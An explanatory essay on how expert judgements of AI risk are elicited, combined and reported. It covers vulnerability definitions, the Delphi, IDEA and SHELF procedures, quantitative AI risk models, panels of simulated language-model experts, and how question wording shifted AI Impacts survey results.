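# Expert ratings of vulnerability to AI risks: how they are elicited, combined and reported as percentages

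## What is an expert rating of vulnerability to AI, and why ask experts for one?

An expert rating of vulnerability to AI is an expert's judgement, on a fixed scale, of how badly a particular AI risk could harm a group of people, a kind of organisation or an industry. Researchers ask experts because most AI harms have not been recorded for long enough to calculate vulnerability from data. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor and 14 industry sectors to 24 AI risks.

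### Risk, severity and probability

The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, defines risk as the potential for adverse consequences for people or ecosystems. Analysts often calculate risk, as the World Bank's glossary of climate terms describes, by multiplying the probability of a harmful event by its expected impact. Probability is the chance that the harm occurs, and severity is the size of the harm if it does. Very different risks can have the same product. A 1% chance of losing $100 million and a 50% chance of losing $2 million both come to $1 million, but few treasurers would treat them alike. This is one reason to ask about severity and probability separately.

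A new kind of event has no long run of past cases from which to calculate a probability. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, takes the usual approach in his lecture slides and defines probability as a statement of one person's belief, informed by all the evidence that person has (Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*). The belief must still obey the laws of probability, so an expert who gives a catastrophe a 30% chance must give its absence a 70% chance. Where plenty of evidence exists on identical, repeated events, the stated belief should converge on the observed frequency.

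### Vulnerability: the bank and the applicant

In a hypothetical case, a bank runs every loan application through an AI system. The system scores people from one part of town lower than their finances warrant, because its developers trained it on records with few borrowers from that area. The bank turns down a woman from that area who could have repaid her loan.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the website for the 272-expert study, would classify the bank as an "AI deployer" in the finance and insurance sector. It would classify the woman as an "affected stakeholder", someone an AI decision affects indirectly, and the risk as unequal performance across groups.

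Saeri and colleagues divide vulnerability into exposure and sensitivity. Exposure is how far an actor's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them. Sensitivity is how much harm the actor would suffer if the hazard occurred. The bank is heavily exposed because its whole lending business passes through the system, but it is not very sensitive to this fault. It loses the interest on a sound loan and may, much later, pay a fine. The applicant is less exposed, since she deals with the system only once in several years, but she is more sensitive because she may lose a house as a result.

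An expert who has to give one rating for exposure and sensitivity together could reasonably rate both the bank and the applicant "highly vulnerable", the bank for its exposure and the applicant for her sensitivity, and the rating alone would not show why. The IPCC separates exposure from vulnerability, which it defines as a predisposition to be adversely affected, including sensitivity to harm and a lack of capacity to cope. By that definition, the applicant is more vulnerable than the bank, especially if no other bank will lend to her, and the bank is only more exposed. Anyone comparing vulnerability ratings across fields therefore needs to check first how each field defines the term.

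In computer security, a vulnerability is instead a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit to steal data or make a system behave unsafely. Both senses can apply in a single rating. One of the 24 risks in the study is "AI security vulnerabilities and attacks", so an expert may rate a bank as highly vulnerable to AI security vulnerabilities. From here on, "vulnerability" means the exposure and sensitivity of people, organisations and sectors.

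### Why experts?

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting judgements from experts in a form that researchers can record, compare and combine. The experts who give judgements for a study are called its panel. In *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010) describe the aim as making explicit what experts know, including what they have never published. One of their examples concerns ultrafine particles, the smallest particles in air pollution. The available studies could not settle how large the health effects were, so the organisers asked experts how strong the evidence for a causal link was and which bodily mechanisms might explain it.

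An insurer pricing cover for house fires doesn't need expert ratings, because it can count past fires. Harms from AI are often harder to count. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written with guidance from more than 100 experts, finds that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. For large AI-assisted attacks with weapons, there is very little to count.

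Other fields have faced the same shortage. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, an ecology paper about threats to New Zealand bays, notes that data on the likelihood and magnitude of emerging risks are typically sparse. The UK government's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* says that large engineering projects are often essentially unique, so engineers have little experience of how the parts will perform together. It adds that the nuclear industry has made extensive use of elicitation.

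The existing record of AI accidents also goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues estimate that, within about a year, the coding tasks AI agents could reliably complete grew from those that take a human programmer under 10 minutes to those that take about half an hour. A count of accidents caused by earlier systems would therefore be a doubtful guide to later ones.

Governments may have to make decisions about AI risks before the data are conclusive. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits may leave the public open to serious harm. They list the Delphi method among the tools for analysing AI risk, along with audits and tests of the models. In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions over several rounds, see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Morgan argues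 that expert elicitation makes sense only when a decision has to be made before the science can be done, and he warns against treating it as a cheap substitute for research. Knol and colleagues regard the result as a temporary summary, good enough for provisional policy until the research has been done.

### The case against asking

One objection to asking experts for a number when data are lacking is that the number is still made up. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which criticizes estimates of the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects (existential risk). They complain of speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They grant that evidence for such a risk may arrive too late to be useful. But governments have to set priorities, and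 they spend little effort on speculative risks such as alien invasion.

Morgan, who has run elicitations for decades and believes in them, raises what may be the more awkward objection, that people can know a great deal about a subject and still be unable to predict it. He trusts experts most on factual questions based on empirical science and well-validated models. The more a question depends on individual and social behaviour, the more he questions whether predictive expertise exists. Much of AI risk depends on such behaviour. For example, how many applicants a biased lending system will hurt by 2030 depends on what banks buy, what regulators tolerate and whether anyone complains.

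The objection applies more strongly to some questions than to others. Saeri and colleagues point out that some of their 24 risks, such as cybercrime, have precedents that experts can partly base an estimate on. Dangerous AI capabilities and the centralisation of power have no historical rate to start from, and the experts disagreed more about them.

Defenders of elicitation reply that people make these guesses anyway, even if they don't state them. A regulator who leaves lending software alone has in effect judged the likely harm to be tolerable, without saying how likely it is or why it is tolerable. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), a statistician's defence of the practice, argues that because practically every part of scientific work involves judgement, it is sensible to make those judgements as carefully as possible. A written estimate also gives other people something to dispute,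 and it can show how unsure the experts are. The UK government's guidance warns that important decisions may rest on estimates about which experts are very unsure.

This reply justifies writing judgements down, but writing them down does not make them accurate, and people give a printed percentage more authority than a hunch voiced in a meeting. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) takes the modest position that expert judgements can be a valuable addition to other evidence, which seems the defensible view. Saeri and colleagues are similarly careful, describing their average probabilities in a footnote as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies.

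### A level or a chance

Experts in these studies give two kinds of answer. One is a level on an ordinal scale, whose levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. For vulnerability, Saeri and colleagues used five levels, numbered 1 to 5: not at all, minimally, moderately, highly and extremely vulnerable. A sector at 4 ranks above a sector at 2, but that doesn't mean it is twice as vulnerable, and the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 4 to 5.

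Verbal ratings can also mean different things to different experts. Morgan reports that members of a scientific advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers to words that the agency was considering for its cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that they would call "likely" differed between members by a factor of about 10,000. That exercise tested words for probability, but "highly vulnerable" is probably not much more precise.

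The other kind of answer is the probability that a specific outcome will happen by a specific date, and the usual rules of probability apply to it. For example, Saeri and colleagues report an average probability of about 12% that dangerous AI capabilities will cause catastrophic harm by 2030, if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. Catastrophic harm included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

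A percent sign does not guarantee that the number is a probability, though. The same study attached two percentages to a single risk, the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks:

| Figure | What the experts did | What the percentage means |
|---|---|---|
| 26.8% | Each picked the three risks that concerned them most | The share of experts who picked this one |
| 21.0% | Each spread 100 points over five levels of severity | The average chance given to catastrophic harm by 2030, without new precautions |

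The 26.8% is a share of experts, not a probability of catastrophe. It would stay the same if every one of those experts thought the chance of catastrophe was tiny but worrying. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, states in its guidance on uncertainty that the fraction of experts who hold a view is not proportional to the probability that the view is correct. Readers of published figures can easily confuse the two, or misread the figures in several other ways.

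The mean, median and spread summarise a panel's answers. Suppose five experts put the chance of some harm at 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 58%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of experts, here 16%. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, here 5%. The spread is how far apart the answers are, here from 2% to 58%. It measures how much the experts disagree, not how uncertain each one is.

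### How to tell whether a probability was any good

An expert who gives an event a 10% chance isn't necessarily wrong if it happens, so many forecasts have to be tested together. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated expert gives each of ten banks a 10% chance of suffering a serious AI-assisted fraud within the year, about one of the ten should suffer one.

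Even if each fraud really has a 10% chance and the banks' outcomes are independent, roughly 35% of such years will have no fraud and roughly 26% will have two or more. Ten forecasts are therefore enough to detect a large error but not a moderate one.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, turns the comparison into a number. For one forecast it is the squared error

(p − o)²

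where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose that one of the ten banks does suffer a fraud. The nine forecasts for the other banks score (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 each, and the forecast for the unlucky bank scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. The average is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. A colleague who had said 30% for every bank would average 0.13, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

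Skill also requires telling higher risks from lower ones. Giving all ten banks 10% is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which one to watch. An expert who had given 60% to the bank that suffered the fraud and 5% to each of the others would have had an average squared error of about 0.02.

Experts in general do poorly on such tests. Morgan summarises 21 studies, covering more than 10,000 questions, using a "surprise index", which measures how often the true value fell outside a range that people were almost certain would contain it. Well-calibrated people would be surprised 2% of the time, but almost all the studies found that people were overconfident and gave ranges that were too narrow. Physicists have made the same mistake. For over two decades, the error ranges around the recommended value for the speed of light did not include the best value known today.

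Vulnerability ratings can't be tested this way unless the researchers define beforehand what each level would look like in practice. Without those definitions, if the bank in the example later refuses hundreds of sound applicants, the refusals won't show whether "highly vulnerable" was the right rating or "extremely vulnerable" would have been better.

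## How are experts' judgements elicited?

The simplest way to elicit expert judgements is to send every expert the same question and average the answers. Formal procedures add steps because people's estimates go wrong in predictable ways. People tend to stay close to the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. They also tend to be overconfident, and in meetings they often defer to whoever is most senior or talks most.

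In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues compare five procedures for use in healthcare decisions, including a modified Delphi method, the IDEA protocol and the Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF). To see how these differ, suppose a banking regulator recruits a panel of experts to estimate what share of the country's banks will suffer a serious AI-assisted fraud next year.

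### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for a US military project. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described it as a series of questionnaires with "controlled opinion feedback" between them. Their experts had to choose American industrial targets as a Soviet planner would and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount (Skulmoski et al., 2007).

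In the regulator's case, each expert first answers a questionnaire alone. The organisers then calculate the median and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, and send these figures to everyone without names. Suppose the median is 5% and the middle half of the answers runs from 3% to 9%. An expert who said 20% can see that her answer is well above most of the others, and she can keep it or change it. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) explains a version with four questionnaires, in which the organisers invite anyone outside the middle half to defend or reconsider their answer. After the last round, the organisers take the median or the mean as the panel's answer, even if the experts still disagree.

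Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, explains the design as a response to problems with ordinary meetings. The person who talks most has a strong influence on the group's answer, although how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Anonymity makes deference harder, because the regulator's experts can't tell whether the 20% came from the governor of the central bank or from a junior analyst. Delphi offers less protection against anchoring and overconfidence. The median that the organisers send round can become an anchor, and if experts are asked only for a single number, the organisers can't tell how unsure each expert is.

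Dalkey tested the Delphi method in 1968, mainly on students from the University of California, Los Angeles. He asked questions whose answers he could look up, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. In one experiment, two groups of five students answered twenty questions, half by discussing them face to face and half by Delphi questionnaire. The questionnaire answer was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion answer on 7. If the two methods were equally accurate, the questionnaire would lead by at least that much about 13% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence that it is better. In a set of 220 questions, the group's median answer changed on 140 after the students saw the first-round results. It moved closer to the truth on 89 of them (64%) and further away on 51.

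Later experiments mostly favour Delphi too. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) counts 12 studies in which Delphi panels were more accurate than the simple average of estimates from people who had no contact with each other, and two in which they were less accurate. Compared with ordinary meetings, Delphi was more accurate five times and less accurate once. These counts ignore the size of the differences, and many of the panellists were students. Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures.

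RAND also published one of the most critical reviews of the method. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted it replaced with more rigorous questionnaires. The later tallies suggest that verdict was too strong. But Rowe and Wright admit that, on a harsh reading, the studies tested different techniques under the same name, since researchers varied the panellists, the feedback and the number of rounds.

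There is little evidence on how large a panel should be. Rowe and Wright recommend 5 to 20 experts and about three rounds, but the two experiments they cite on panel size, with between 3 and 11 members, found no clear differences in accuracy. Dalkey built artificial groups by drawing answers at random from his data, and found that the average error was still falling at 29 members, the most he tried. The 272-expert AI study used a far larger panel than Rowe and Wright recommend or Dalkey tested. A panel that large allows comparisons between subgroups, but its members can't realistically read and weigh everyone else's reasons.

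### Learning or giving in?

The main objection to Delphi is that experts may change their answers to fit in with the group rather than because they have learned something. Suppose the expert who said 20% sees the median of 5% and answers 8% in the next round. She may have realised that she was counting attempted frauds as well as successful ones, or she may simply have disliked disagreeing with the group. Psychologists call the first influence informational and the second normative. Both make answers converge, so researchers can't tell from convergence alone which one occurred.

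Some of Dalkey's own results support the objection. The further a student's first answer was from the group's median, the more likely the student was to change it, and this "pull of the median" was much stronger than any pull towards the true answer. The answers also converged faster than they improved. For a given amount of spread, the group's error was larger in the second round than in the first, so agreement reached through feedback was a worse guide to accuracy than initial agreement.

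Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue from research in social psychology that anonymity doesn't remove all pressure towards consensus. For example, a panellist who sounds confident may sway the others, who take confidence as a sign of status, even if that panellist knows no more than they do. Rowe and Wright cite two experiments in which groups that answered the same questions again without seeing anyone else's answers did as well as the groups that received feedback, or better, so feedback may add nothing beyond the chance to reconsider.

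An improvement in accuracy between rounds doesn't necessarily mean that the experts have learned anything. Dalkey found that the students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate to begin with than those who changed. Suppose the true share of banks is 5%, and five experts answer 5%, 6%, 19%, 25% and 30%, which gives a mean of 17%. The first two keep their answers. The other three move halfway towards the mean, to 18%, 21% and 23.5%, and the new mean is 14.7%. Although nobody has learned anything about fraud, the panel's answer has improved because the experts who were most wrong moved the most.

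Dalkey found, though, that this mechanism explained only part of the improvement. Among students whose first answers were equally far from the median, those who were further from the truth changed more. He took this to mean that the group had some information it had not used in the first round, which the second round somehow brought out.

In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright varied what panellists saw between rounds of a Delphi. Some panellists answered again with no feedback, some saw the group's averages, and some saw the panellists' reasons without the averages. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the others did, but their changes tended to be towards the truth, and their accuracy improved the most. This is good evidence that people can learn from a Delphi, and that averages alone mostly make them conform.

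In the 1960s, Dalkey tried sharing participants' reasons with the group and found that this didn't help. But his participants were students guessing at almanac facts, so their reasons were probably not worth much. This explanation fits a 1971 experiment described by Rowe and Wright, in which computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field and less accurate on questions outside it. Members of a panel on AI risks will usually have to answer both kinds of question, since few people know enough about cyberattacks, labour markets and biology to have good reasons on all of them.

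Organisers can reduce the problem by asking everyone for reasons and keeping the first-round answers. Readers can then at least see how far the panel's answers moved and which arguments it had available at the time.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Its designers worked in ecology and conservation, where there is rarely money for face-to-face meetings or a trained facilitator (Methods Blog, *Who to Trust?*, 2018). They therefore made it possible to run the whole procedure remotely.

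Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes the protocol's steps. The organisers recruit a diverse group of experts. Each expert investigates the problem alone and gives a private first estimate. The organisers show the group everyone's estimates without names, and a facilitator leads a discussion of them. Each expert then gives a second, anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

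The discussion is the main difference from Delphi. It lets the experts share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, and the facilitator doesn't press for agreement. If half of the regulator's panel thinks "serious fraud" means a loss of more than $1 million and the other half thinks it means more than $100 million, a few minutes of discussion will reveal this sooner than several rounds of sharing medians. The drawback is that the experts now know who is arguing for what, so they may again defer to one another. The second estimate is anonymous to limit this.

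IDEA also has a particular way of asking for each number, which its designers introduced to reduce overconfidence. The expert answers four questions in order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

The extremes come first because people who start with a best guess tend to anchor on it and then add a little on either side. The fourth question lets each expert choose how wide a range to give. It also makes the ranges hard to compare, because one expert may be 60% confident in hers and another 90% confident in his. The organisers therefore rescale all the ranges to one level of confidence. If L, H and B are the lowest, highest and best values, C is the stated confidence and S is the common level, then

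new lowest value = B − (B − L) × S/C

new highest value = B + (H − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert says that between 2% and 12% of banks will suffer a serious fraud, with a best guess of 4%, and is 60% confident in the range. At a common level of 80%, S/C is 4/3, so each end of the range moves to 4/3 of its original distance from the best guess, giving roughly 1.3% to 14.7%. This adjustment is crude and assumes that the expert's stated confidence is accurate. If her 60% ranges contain the true value much less than 60% of the time, the rescaled range will still be too narrow.

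Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the procedure on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups, collected their judgements remotely and later compared them with what happened. They present IDEA as a practical way to improve judgements. Every participant answered in the four-question format, so the study couldn't show how much better this format is than asking for a single number.

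Experiments on an older procedure, the nominal group technique, provide some evidence on whether talking is better than writing. As in IDEA, people estimate privately, talk, and then estimate privately again. Rowe and Wright found two studies in which the technique was more accurate than Delphi, three with no notable difference and one in which Delphi was better. On that evidence, an organiser might as well choose whichever is easier to arrange.

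### The Sheffield framework

The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF at the University of Sheffield. It requires more of the panel than Delphi or IDEA. A small group of experts meets with a facilitator and, by the end of the meeting, produces one probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible value is.

The experts first review the evidence together. Each one then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, followed by a median and quartiles. For the regulator's question, the expert thinks the true share of banks is equally likely to be above or below the median. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows all the curves to the group. An expert whose curve peaks at 3% and one whose curve peaks at 15% then have to explain their reasoning to each other.

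After the discussion, the group agrees on a single probability curve. Experts can do this while still holding different views, because the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer who had heard the whole discussion would believe. For example, they might agree on a median of 6%, a 50% chance that the share lies between 4% and 9%, and a small chance that it exceeds 20%.

Having experts answer privately first protects against deference, and starting from the extremes helps counter anchoring and overconfidence, as in IDEA. A trained facilitator can also challenge a range that looks too narrow, which a questionnaire can't do. But the group completes the final step openly, so the most senior person may sway the others' views of what an impartial observer would think. The quality of the result therefore depends heavily on the facilitator.

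Few studies have directly tested how accurate SHELF's distributions are. Dalkey's experiments give some reason for caution about discussion in general. In one, 23 people answered twenty questions, saw the group's medians and quartiles, and answered again. The group's median improved on eight questions and got worse on four. They then discussed the questions in twos and threes and answered a third time, and the median improved on nine questions and got worse on eight. Those groups had no trained facilitator or file of evidence, so the comparison with SHELF is loose.

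The single curve is convenient for calculations, but readers need the individual curves to see whether the experts agreed at once or were still far apart when the meeting ended.

### Elicitation inside AI risk models

SaferAI, a research organisation, has used expert elicitation to connect what AI systems can do in tests with the harm they might cause. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, began with a model of a criminal attack on a large company. The model breaks the attack into steps. In its simplest form, the expected yearly loss is

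N × A × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × D

where N is the number of criminal groups, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, D is the damage from a successful attack, and each p is the probability of completing one stage after completing the stages before it.

Murray and colleagues elicited only p₂, the chance that the criminals succeed in creating and deploying malware. They told the experts that this chance was 25% without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. They then asked what it would be if the criminals had a language model that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. The experts answered five times, each time for a model that could solve harder problems.

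The researchers followed IDEA's sequence of steps, but the experts gave a single number each time instead of answering the four questions. The experts had 15 minutes for each level of difficulty: 7.5 to read and estimate, 5 to discuss and 2.5 to revise. The researchers invited 20 experts, and seven answered at every level. The researchers then excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question.

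The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the language models of early 2025 and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest problems. The second range is wide mainly because the panel worked in two groups, which came to different conclusions. At the easiest level, all the final answers were between 25.5% and 30%. At the hardest, the three remaining members of one group answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two remaining members of the other both answered 38%. The first group thought that a language model that could solve such hard problems would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought that tidy test problems had little in common with a messy real attack.

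The mean of those five answers is about 58%, which nobody on the panel believed. If the researchers had convened only one of the groups, they would have reported close agreement on about 72% or about 38%, depending on the group. Agreement after discussion may therefore reflect whichever argument happened to persuade that particular group.

The study also shows how hard it is to tell learning from conformity. At the easiest level, one expert answered 75% before the discussion and 30% after it. The published table gives no reason for the change. The expert may have corrected a misreading or may have simply gone along with the group. Anchoring probably also played a part, since the experts could see the 25% figure, and some said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their answer with each harder problem.

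Even so, the structure has advantages over asking for the total yearly loss. Experts can answer about the step they know, and anyone who disagrees can see which number to dispute. The structure also shows how much each number affects the result. Raising p₂ from 25% to 30% increases the expected loss by a fifth, and raising it to 65% multiplies the loss by 2.6. Errors multiply too, so if all three probabilities are 1.5 times their correct values, the final figure is about 3.4 times its correct value.

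SaferAI's later paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), uses a procedure closer to full IDEA. Experts estimate each value alone in the four-question format, discuss their first estimates together and then estimate again. A risk model may have tens of such values, and the experts estimate each one at five levels of AI capability. With 20 values, each expert answers 100 sets of four questions per round, giving 800 numbers over two rounds. SaferAI therefore lets the experts complete the rounds in their own time over a longer period.

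Few specialists have time to take part in elicitation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, mentions generalist forecasters with good records as a partial substitute. Some participants doubted that these forecasters would do as well on highly technical and novel questions about AI.

### Panels of language models

Another possible substitute is a panel of language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran the Delphi method with models as both the experts and the organiser. They say that a three-round Delphi with people typically takes three to four months. Their rerun of Murray and colleagues' study with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69.

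Researchers set up five copies of one language model and give each a different persona, such as a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer or a compliance officer. Each copy receives the same evidence and produces an estimate, a plausible range and a written reason. Another copy, acting as mediator, summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values without attributing them. The five copies use this summary to revise their estimates, and the researchers take the mean or median.

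Lorenz and Fritz first checked estimates of this kind against known answers. They took published results for AI agents on three sets of computer-security tests, hid one result at a time, and had the panel estimate it from the remaining results and a description of the agent. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. Guessing the other agents' average gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

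This is a real success, but the panels gave only one round of estimates, so the test doesn't show whether the Delphi steps help. The panels also worked from a table of closely comparable results, and nobody has such a table for the harms in an AI risk model. Their ranges did worse than their point estimates, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the tests.

For questions without known answers, Lorenz and Fritz compared the panels with human experts. In the comparison with Murray and colleagues' study, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from those of the higher human group by 5 percentage points on average. The two human groups, which had seven people in total, differed from each other by 16.6 points, so the GPT-5.1 panel differed from the lower group by at least 11.6. The Claude Opus 4.1 panel's estimates were generally higher, and differed from those of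 the higher human group by 12.8 points.

They also reran a larger study of ransomware, with nine human experts, and a well-known study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. On probabilities in the ransomware study, the simulated panels were close to the human medians. On open-ended quantities they could be far off:

| Quantity | Human median | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
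| Criminal groups, with the most capable AI | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group, with the most capable AI | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Sea-level rise from ice sheets by 2050, strong warming | 120 mm | about 65 mm | about 65 mm |

The ice-sheet study came out before the developers trained these language models, so its results may have been in the training data. The models' estimates for 2050 were still well below the human experts' estimates.

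A human panel is useful partly because its members know different things and make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out in an average. Five copies of one language model have the same training and will often make the same mistake. Suppose that each member's error has the same variance and that ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors. A panel of n members is then worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

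independent ones. With no correlation, five experts count as five. With a correlation of 0.9, they count as about 1.1, and their agreement says little more than a single answer would.

Giving the language models different personas did little to vary their estimates. In the ransomware study, copies of the same model with different personas differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after the mediator's summary. Different models with the same persona differed by 4.8 points in the first round and by 4.4 after the summary. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the specialists in the malware study with five identical "superforecasters", the panel's average estimates changed by only 2 to 3 points. The final round alone would show five experts in near-perfect agreement, although most of that agreement came from using the same language model five times.

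The objection about conformity applies here too, as one ransomware question shows unusually clearly. It asked for the average ransom. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and their average payment is $550,000. All the human experts started from the $550,000, as the study intended. In each simulated panel, four of the five copies multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. The fifth copy of Claude Opus 4.1 used the intended reading and answered $575,000. After receiving a summary that described one expert as notably higher than the rest, it lowered its answer to $275,000, on the grounds that it was an outlier and "should moderate downward". The fifth copy of GPT-5.1 also used the intended reading, but it kept its answer and correctly suggested in its written reason that the others were mixing up the two quantities.

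Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning. They reworded the question and ran it again, and every copy's first estimate was then within 6% of $550,000. Researchers can rarely rerun a question with a human panel, because the experts are no longer available. Simulated panels are easy to rerun, so their best use may be finding bad questions before real experts spend time on them.

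*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists further problems with simulated experts, including a bias towards well-documented settings and the difficulty of checking answers when nobody knows the truth. It recommends putting simulated experts through a structured process like those used for people. Lorenz and Fritz advise judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round estimates and by the differences between language models, because the mediator's summary narrows the final spread. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may well share errors that neither measure would reveal.

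## How far do wording and choice of experts change the answers?

The ransomware question misled simulated experts, but human experts' answers also depend on how a question is worded and who is asked. Much of the evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveyed researchers with papers at leading AI conferences. The group gives randomly chosen sets of respondents different versions of a question. Large random sets should have similar views on average, so a clear difference between their answers almost certainly comes from the version they were given.

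### Every task or every job

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Because occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, so the two dates should be close together.

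They were decades apart in all four surveys:

| Survey | Every task: 50% chance by | Every occupation: 50% chance by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026.

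Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out that the two questions differed in more than one word. Before respondents estimated when all occupations would be automated, they gave estimates for four particular ones, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job probably pushed their answers later. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A minister who read only one of the two results could conclude that full automation was likely within a working lifetime or that it was unlikely before the next century, depending on which result it was.

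Small changes in wording also make it hard to compare surveys by different teams. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues worded many questions differently, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, which limits comparison between the two.

### Fix the year or fix the probability

AI Impacts also varies whether it asks respondents for years or for probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, half of the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half saw three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and gave the probability that machines would reach the milestone within each.

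Fixed-probability and fixed-year questions are two ways of asking for the same curve. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away, in 2057. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found a difference in the same direction. Grace and colleagues did not know which format was more accurate, and the published date of 2047 combines the two groups.

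Part of the second group's date may come from the researchers' calculations. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 40% within 40. She hasn't said when the chance will reach 50%, so the researchers fit a curve to her three answers and read the date off it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, identifies fitting these curves and combining them as the two steps that require the analyst's judgement.

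In the 272-expert study, participants estimated the chance of harm by a fixed year, 2030. If question format affects forecasts of harms as it does forecasts of milestones, this format will have produced lower probabilities than asking when each harm would become likely.

### Versions of the extinction question

In 2023, respondents also received one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

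| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI advances of any kind, because the second includes the first. But respondents gave the first a higher mean and a higher median. The difference between the means, 3.2 points, is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2022 survey found a gap in the same direction. Nobody saw more than one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent. People often judge a specific story more likely than the general outcome that includes it, which psychologists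 call the conjunction fallacy. A panel may therefore give a higher number to "criminals clone an executive's voice and steal from a bank" than to "criminals use AI to steal from a bank".

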